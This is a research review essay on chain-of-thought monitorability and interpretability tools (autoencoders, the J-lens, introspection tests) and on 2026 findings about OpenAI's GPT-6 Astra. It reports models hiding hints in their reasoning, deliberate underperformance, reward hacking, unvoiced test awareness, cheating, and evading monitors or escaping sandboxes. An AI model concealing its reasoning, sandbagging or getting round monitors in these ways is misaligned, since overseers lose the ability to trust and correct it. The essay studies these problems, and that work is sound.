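When the prompt told the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model to conceal the suggestion, running it for eight loops instead of the usual four cut the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The score changed little on the other five tasks. The drops didn't match changes in accuracy. Yet looped models were no less monitorable overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth, though this comparison is noisier because the models also differ in training data and writing style. Extra loops seem to make concealment easier on some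 tasks, but we can't predict how informative a model's text will be from a looped design alone.

### The monitorability tax

A developer who keeps written reasoning still has to decide how much of it to pay for. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much a monitor can learn from that reasoning, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some change the prompt and test whether the monitor can tell why the answer changed. Others use maths problems with only a few possible methods and test whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

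Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and reading the chain of thought worked far better than reading only answers and actions. OpenAI then trained models spanning two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, and ran each with different amounts of reasoning. A small model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the performance of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model can do more of its reasoning within each forward pass.

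OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computing this switch requires and the small loss of capability that remains, which are the two forms of a legibility tax. It gives no single figure for either. Suppose the small model needs a tenth of the computation per token but writes 15 times as many tokens. It then uses 1.5 times as much computation in total, so the tax is 1.5. If it also produces each token in a third of the time, the user waits five times as long. OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so a repeat could give different results.

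A developer can instead ask the model questions afterwards, such as whether it used a hint, which takes less compute. These questions improved monitoring, mainly when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply as well as the reply. A developer can save them for suspicious cases.

### Paying for clearer text

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from rewards for correct answers. Its chains of thought often mixed languages. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly reduced performance, but kept it because people found the results easier to read.

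OpenAI's prover-verifier training produced solutions that people could check, but it reduced accuracy much more. Kim and Lee avoided nearly all of a similar loss by adding a rewriting step, but this step did not make the original reasoning any clearer.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) try to improve the reasoning itself. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to write shorter chains of thought. Another model rated these from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether they include all the necessary reasoning) and legibility (whether a person could follow them). After this training, the combined score on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

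To reverse this, they had the model write several chains of thought for the same question, each followed by an answer. They rewarded a chain if it made its answer more likely than the chains did on average. Suppose one chain gives its answer a probability of 0.8, and three others give that answer 0.2. The average is 0.35, so the first chain makes the answer about 2.3 times as likely as average and earns a reward. A chain that says nothing specific earns no reward. They also limited how much the answers following a given chain can change, which makes it harder for the model to invent a private code.

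This recovered 56.3% of the lost score while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 23.6% and kept 72.5%. In a separate test, Anwar and colleagues started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. A monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer text alone raised detection to only 3.9%, so most of the improvement came from the content of the added text.

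### Readable and faithful

Making a model reason in words is of little use if the words don't report what actually determined its answer. Text that does report this is faithful, and text that a person can follow is readable. A chain of thought can have either property without the other. R1-Zero's mixture of languages could have been faithful but hard to read. If a model follows a hint and then writes a tidy derivation that leaves the hint out, the derivation is readable but unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models leaned towards "A" on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

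High clarity scores can't show whether a chain of thought caused the answer, and neither can Anwar and colleagues' reward. A model might choose an answer first and then write a chain of thought to justify it. That text would predict the answer perfectly without having caused it. A better test is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by inserting mistakes into chains of thought, and found that models relied on the text heavily for some tasks and hardly at all for others. A chain of thought has Smith's causal connection only when the model uses what it wrote.

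The argument about depth helps predict when that will be. If a problem needs more dependent steps than one pass can hold, the model has to pass intermediate results through the text, which makes the text part of the computation. Following a hint or agreeing with a user takes very few steps, so a model can do it without writing anything down. This fits OpenAI's results, in which most reasoning was fairly easy to monitor but monitorability was very low on a test of flattering the user. A monitor should therefore be better at catching a long plan than a simple bias.

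A chain of thought may not mean what it appears to mean, even when the model needs it to do the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models that needed a chain of thought struggled to complete a task while also following instructions to get past a monitor. But a transformer can in theory hide a second message in ordinary-looking sentences, and they expect that training a model to do so would eventually work. This training would not change the model's opaque serial depth.

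## Can an efficient but opaque model be read on demand?

The compiler for the language Self kept programs fast and rebuilt a readable view only when a programmer asked for one. Researchers are trying to do something similar with neural networks by leaving the model as it is and building a separate tool that translates its activations into something people can follow. If this worked well, a company could run the most efficient design available and translate its activations only when someone wanted to inspect them.

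Deoptimization also suggests a strict test for such tools. Once Self had rebuilt a program's source-level state, the program continued from that state and produced the same results. If a tool's version of an activation captures everything the model uses, researchers should be able to substitute it for the original without changing what the model does next.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation, which may be a list of several thousand numbers, into a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is itself a list of numbers, and the autoencoder learns the dictionary by practising on activations, rebuilding each one from only a few features. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is most active and give it a name. With made-up numbers and names, a result might look like this:

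```
activation  ≈  4.1 × (legal text) + 2.7 × (negation) + 0.9 × (end of a list)
```

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. They then ran GPT-4 with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the original activations at one layer. It predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. This loss measures how much the readable version leaves out. It doesn't affect users, because GPT-4 can still run on its original activations.

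An older scoring method gives the same autoencoder 98.2%, because it compares the increase in loss from using the reconstruction with the increase from setting all the activations at that layer to zero. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.0 and zeroing the layer raises it to 10.0. If the model's loss is 2.144 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder has avoided 98.2% of that increase, but lowering the loss from 2.144 to 2.0 can take a very large amount of training.

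Another common score is the share of the activation variance that the reconstruction explains. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that up to 99.9% of this variance can lie along a single direction, which is easy to reconstruct. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside that direction. Across the models they tested, the missed share ranged from 12% to 33%.

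They also trained several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run. Removing the dominant direction before training fixed most of this problem, but across whole dictionaries only 44% to 68% of features recurred. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations may therefore list different features, whereas two debuggers should list the same variables for the same machine code.

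### Natural language autoencoders

A feature still needs someone to work out what it means. In May 2026, a team at Anthropic replaced the dictionary with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two language models, each of which starts as a copy of the model under study:

```
activation  →  verbalizer  →  explanation in English  →  reconstructor  →  rebuilt activation
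```

The verbalizer receives the activation in a slot in its prompt where a token's numbers would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs. It has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a final step that outputs a new activation.

Training works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one.
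2. The verbalizer practises producing these guesses from the real activations, and the reconstructor practises the reverse.
3. The verbalizer writes explanations of new activations, and the reconstructor turns them back into activations.
4. The verbalizer earns more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to shrink the same difference. Training then repeats from step 3.

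The team scores the result by comparing its error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

```
variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation / error of the average)
```

If the errors are 0.3 and 1.0, the score is 0.7. The models typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after step 2 and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. A dominant direction could inflate this score, as it does for sparse autoencoders, but the team first scales all activations to the same length, which may reduce the effect.

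The objective does not require the text to be true or in English. In early experiments without the practice stage, some runs drifted into garbled text while the score kept rising, so the team checked whether the finished explanations contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor uses mostly their ordinary meaning.

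The reconstructor also lets people edit a model's state by editing text. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed the other rhyme words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. The edit worked about half the time, giving endings such as "a ferocious mouse". This is a loose version of the causal connection that Smith required. But replacing the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text didn't change the rhyme.

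### What the audits found

Anthropic used the method while checking Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language long before the answer began, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue to it. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

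In another case, the auditors gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that answer. A separate technique, which traces how features affect the output, supported this account.

The team also looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the explanation of any token referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were flagged, and in seven of those 10 Claude never voiced the suspicion. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Nobody can check directly what Claude suspected, but making the prompts more realistic lowered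 the number of flagged responses or left it the same, as one would expect if the measure tracks suspicion.

The most demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find the cause of its odd behaviour. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The natural language autoencoder's explanations mentioned reward models when it was trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint, but never when it was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through.

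### How explanations go wrong

Many of the statements in these explanations are false. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about people or things and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Anthropic's auditors look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other means.

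These figures cover claims about the input text, which anyone can check against that text. Auditors care most about claims about what the model is doing with the text, and the error rate for those is unknown. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might also make inferences from an activation that the original model never made.

Participants in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested how much the explanations depend on Claude's initial guesses. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, they trained one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and another from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false:

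| Initial guesses | Variance explained | Claims that fit the text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

An autoencoder can rebuild activations almost as well when nearly everything it writes is false. One explanation is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and reconstruction depends mostly on the paragraph about that word. Training removed useless material, but a false statement survives if it helps the reconstructor. When the experimenters had Claude add a call for the destruction of Carthage to every guess, the verbalizer stopped repeating it within 100 rounds.

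Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and the experimenters used a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for the same model. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder was right far more often, even though it explained only 0.61 of the variance. That is reassuring about larger models, but it is further evidence that an auditor can't use reconstruction accuracy to judge how much to believe an autoencoder.

### The J-lens

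In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a cheaper readout in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. It works as follows:

1. Take an activation from a middle layer and calculate how a tiny change to each of its numbers would change each number in the last layer, for that token and the ones after it. The resulting table is called a Jacobian matrix.
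2. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts.
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by the average table, then apply the model's own final step, which turns last-layer numbers into a score for each token.

An activation can affect the output in ways specific to one text. Averaging across texts filters out these effects and leaves the activation's general tendency to make a word appear in the output.

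The main experiment used prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, a swap produced the predicted new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

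Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the numbers did, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction simply contains some of the number 8.

The lens covers only a small part of the model's state, the part that a few word directions can describe. Anthropic calls this part the J-space. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. The researchers built a representation of each unstated concept and split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

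Other processing bypasses the J-space. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space as the model processed a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named a French author, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An auditor using the J-lens could therefore miss habits the model carries out automatically. The standard lens also handles only single-token concepts, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

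The paper compares the J-space to a theory of human consciousness. Bergmann (2026) notes in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* that many readers took this comparison as a claim that Claude is conscious. Anthropic makes no such claim, and the lens works the same way whether or not Claude is conscious.

### Can a model report its own activations?

All these tools let an outsider read the model. A self-legible model would have to do some of this reading unaided. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested this in 2025 by planting a known state in a model. The experimenters recorded the model's activations as it prepared to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a list of numbers representing bread. They told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the "bread" numbers to its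 activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

Claude Opus 4.1 both noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, at the best layer and strength. Its report of noticing something usually came before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection by rereading its own reply. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

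Later experiments with open models found that noticing and naming are different abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried 821 concepts on two large models, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters:

| Model | Noticed | Noticed and named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
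| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The Qwen and Llama figures come from each model's best layer for that measure and leave out incoherent replies, so they aren't directly comparable with Gemma's. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the experimenters had injected. It seems to detect that something is unusual and then guess. Injection also made Qwen more likely to agree with strange suggestions. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. But at the layers Lederman and Mahowald trusted most, it reported an injected thought more often than it agreed with any of these suggestions.

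Gemma's results depended on its training. Before its developers trained it as an assistant, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Suppressing the internal direction that leads Gemma to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, perhaps because assistants learn to deny having thoughts.

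Small models show less evidence of introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that an injection made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" when asked about the injection, but raised the chance of a "yes" just as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer about whether anything had changed in every usable trial, but was less confident in that answer when the experimenters had interfered. Given one trial with interference and one without, comparing its confidence in the two would identify the trial with interference about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) discusses a test that can rule out a bias towards "yes" by asking which of several sentences the experimenters disturbed.

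Experiments with the J-lens suggest why reports cover so little. Its developers injected directions for single words and began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model then named the right concept in most trials. It rarely did so when they injected only the part of a concept that lies outside the J-space, although that part holds about 93% of the concept's variance.

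A monitor would need to be far more reliable than these experiments establish. A model with a false-alarm rate of 1% could still raise none in 100 trials. Suppose one internal state in 1,000 is abnormal, and the model flags 20% of abnormal states and 1% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 states, it would correctly flag 20 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The experiments also used artificial abnormal states, and a model may be better or worse at detecting those that arise naturally.

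### Recording a mapping or learning one

The Self compiler recorded where each variable went, but training a neural network produces no such record. Even if a developer saved every change to every weight, the log would not show what the weights came to represent. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders have to learn a mapping from examples, while the J-lens estimates one from average effects. When a readout looks wrong, there is no original text to compare it with.

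Researchers could narrow the gap by testing the tools on networks whose contents they know. For example, transformers compiled with Tracr have source code to check against. A tool that fails to recover a variable from one of them deserves little trust elsewhere, though success wouldn't prove much about trained networks. Models with planted secrets, like the altered Haiku 3.5, are closer to the real problem. The tests should also include models without secrets, because an auditor needs to know how often a tool reports a secret that isn't there.

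Agreement between independently trained tools would also help. If two natural language autoencoders start from different guesses and still produce the same claim, the claim is less likely to come from the guesses. A stronger test is whether a readout predicts what will happen when someone changes the model's state. The J-lens passes this test up to 70% of the time on simple factual prompts. The strictest test is replacement, which the GPT-4 autoencoder failed by a wide margin.

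### What each readout costs

| Method | Preparation | Each reading |
|---|---|---|
| Deoptimization | The compiler keeps records as it works | Look up a record and rebuild the function calls |
| Sparse autoencoder | 40 billion tokens for the GPT-4 dictionary | A matrix multiplication, plus naming the features |
| Natural language autoencoder | 576 GPU-hours for the main stage, for Gemma 3 27B | About 500 tokens of text |
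| J-lens | Jacobians over 1,000 prompts | Two matrix multiplications |
| Asking the model | None | A short reply |

The matrix multiplications vary widely in size. For a model with seven billion parameters, 4,096 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, reading one layer with the J-lens takes about 430 million multiplications, or 6% of the work of processing a token. For the same model, a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features would need about 67 million to find the active ones. One with 16 million features and 10,000 numbers per activation would need 160 billion.

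Natural language autoencoders take much more compute to run. Explaining every token of a 5,000-token answer would mean writing 2.5 million tokens, 500 times the length of the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Explaining only 50 tokens takes 25,000 tokens of text. If a company did this for one answer in 100, it would add about 5% to the tokens its models write, a legibility tax of roughly 1.05. But a sample this small can miss important passages. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, Claude sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, and the 50 sampled tokens often missed the passage where it did so.

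## Is readable reasoning being lost in deployed AI?

A company needs these readouts less if its model writes out its reasoning in informative text. In 2026, several groups reported that this text was becoming less informative in publicly available models. Much of the evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September.

### The dispute over Astra's design

Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, which means looping a transformer's layers. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) notes that the story relied on an anonymous source. He also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as saying that the news, if true,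 "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) gives efficiency as the motive for looping. The technique can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models. Published tests on small models support this only in part. Looped models needed more computation than ordinary ones to predict text equally well, although they did better on reasoning. If looping saves OpenAI money, the savings may come from storing fewer weights or writing fewer tokens, and fewer tokens would leave less for a monitor to read.

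Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence.

If Pachocki meant opaque serial depth, the longest computation between two pieces of text, his figure rules out the most worrying designs, which pass long chains of vectors from step to step. But even doubling the depth could remove a lot of text. In the earlier 100-round calculation, a model that ran through 120 layers instead of 60 would have to write down four intermediate results instead of eight.

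### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability in OpenAI's own tests. It mainly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the standard tests come from OpenAI's 2025 monitorability study, in which a second model acts as monitor and answers questions about what the first one did. The score is roughly

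```
share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears
```

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). OpenAI tested monitors that were given only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answers, or everything.

The monitor that saw only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains of thought. At medium effort, Astra writes much less than Sol and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in two others. One of those two used health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning presented them as independent conclusions.

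The monitor given only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this is a real improvement, since Astra acknowledged hints in its final answers more often in some tests. In another test, Astra was only worse at hiding what it had done. The monitor given everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, so clearer actions didn't make up for the missing text.

OpenAI also tested Astra under instructions to evade monitoring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, ran separate tests of related abilities. These are some of the results in the card:

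| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed instructions about its reasoning text (OpenAI, 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed instructions about its reasoning text (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of maths solved without written working (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate errors caught from reasoning text alone, when told to hide them (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |

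Each maths figure is a time horizon, the time a strong student would need for problems of the difficulty at which the model solves half. Astra's is 8.6 times Sol's, although AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. It's hard to tell how much of the increase comes from extra depth, because Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol, and a problem that takes a student nine times as long doesn't necessarily have nine times as many dependent steps.

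For the last row, OpenAI told the models to get answers wrong on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge. Actions reveal little about this behaviour, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't answer correctly or chose not to. On a software test with the same instructions, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor had access to everything Astra did and wrote but detected only 2.1% of the deliberate failures.

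Monitors did much better at catching conspicuous actions and long reasoning. A monitor with access to everything caught every successful attack on an off-limits server. It also noticed every time Astra secretly worked on maths problems that took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. This fits the argument about depth, since work too long for a single pass still has to go through the text.

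Astra also seems to misbehave less than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. The monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, so a less informative chain could lower the count. But Astra also did better in tests that graded its actions, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. For example, when a warning blocked part of a task, Sol looked for a way around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%.

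OpenAI revised the card on three dates in September, but its list of changes includes none to the monitorability results.

### Pachocki's explanation

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's "ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI's approach has been to reward a model for its results and not grade its reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in that reasoning. Pachocki gives three reasons why this approach is working less well.

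Models now mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the line between graded and ungraded text. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes them much more capable even when they write no reasoning.

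Looping isn't on this list. Kahn reports that Pachocki had already predicted monitoring might get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". In the system card, OpenAI says more narrowly that it is "quite confident" architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning text. It doesn't say the same about Astra's ability to work without text, where one would expect extra depth to help.

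### Two complaints about Astra

Some critics objected that Astra itself would be harder to monitor. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that using recurrent depth was "potentially reckless". In July, several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation, and investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

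The system card confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, but it doesn't establish that looping is the cause. AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, though Astra wrote in a more compressed style than Sol and used more unclear phrases. In the earlier experiments with Ouro and other open models, looped models were no harder to monitor overall than ordinary ones. Those models were much smaller than Astra, so the results are weak evidence about looping's effect on Astra.

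The other complaint is about precedent. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Hashim describes a similar view, that no company should give up any monitorability for performance, because even a small step weakens the norm.

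Test results for Astra can't settle this complaint, because a series of modest increases in depth can add up to a large one. If five successive models each doubled the depth of the one before, the last would be 32 times as deep as the original. Pachocki shares some of this concern. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), he has warned against a race into unmonitorability, and he co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are.

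### Control over the reasoning text

Six months before Astra, OpenAI's results had been much more reassuring. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduced a test of "controllability". In the test, a model gets a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. A low score is good for monitoring, because a model that can't change its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either.

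The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued anyway. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it. So did reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It cut one small open model's score by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but said that nobody knew why it was low or whether it would stay low.

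The score has since risen. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Astra's score isn't directly comparable with the 15.4% from March, which isn't limited to chains of this length. The effect of training also reversed. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI hadn't seen in previous models.

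OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it published the card, but it had found that controllability rose together with the ability to work without text. This may be because a model that can solve a problem silently doesn't need the text, so it can write whatever it is told to. In one of the card's examples, Astra was told to think about something else, described a sunlit desk and then answered the question correctly. If this explanation is right, a high score partly measures how easy the problems have become for the model, and control should be much weaker on harder ones. In AISI's tests, Astra's control fell significantly over longer stretches of reasoning, which is consistent with this explanation.

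### Better prediction and less text

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examined whether pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models affect monitorability. Its two proxies for monitorability were controllability and how capable a model is without a chain of thought. Better pretraining and some changes to architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability.

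Pretraining quality is usually measured by perplexity, which reflects how much probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next:

```
perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual tokens)
```

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

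Lower perplexity might reduce the need for written reasoning because most text gives results without showing the work. A web page might contain only "17 × 24 = 408". To give "408" a high probability, the model has to multiply the numbers in a single pass, without writing intermediate steps. Pretraining rewards this kind of calculation billions of times, whether or not the developer intends it.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity consistently lead to finished models that can do more without a chain of thought. (A base model is one that has been through pretraining only.) draganover also argues that changes to architecture, such as Astra's reported looping, can add to the effect.

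A correlation across models can't show how much of the effect comes from pretraining, because newer models often differ from older ones in architecture and later training as well. Memorisation could also produce part of the correlation. If a maths problem and its answer appear in the training data, a model that remembers them will predict that text better and also answer the problem without any working. Testing models on problems written after their training ended would help separate memorisation from calculation.

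OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies. They measure what a model can do, which may differ from what it normally does. A model may write out its reasoning even if it could answer without doing so, and it may have no tendency to disguise its reasoning even if it could. OpenAI still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. On X, Pachocki said only that monitoring could become harder.

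### Beyond OpenAI

AISI has tested models from several developers. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. They warned that its foundations would probably erode unless someone intervened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues followed up on 2 December 2026 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* with results from tests of new models. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

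According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without written working Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. No earlier model that AISI tested had got beyond about six minutes. These estimates are higher than those in OpenAI's card, but the increase is similar, roughly sevenfold compared with ninefold in the card. Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

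Another of AISI's tests asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs, and a newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%.

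These percentages exclude refusals, and Mythos refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions. The test doesn't measure readable reasoning, but if monitors can rely less on a model's actions, they have to rely more on what it writes, which makes readable reasoning more important.

AISI has also tested models for cheating, which means exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it as intended. AISI reports that every model it tested attempted to cheat, and that models often didn't reason about cheating in their chains of thought. Like following a hint, taking an obvious shortcut requires few dependent steps, so some gaps in readable reasoning are unrelated to Astra or looping.

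Developers are hard to compare because they publish different things. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: whether the reasoning reads naturally, whether it is faithful, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the reasoning helps them. The paper also reports an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of which covers all four. OpenAI's long account of Astra's problems may therefore make Astra look worse than rivals whose developers have published less.

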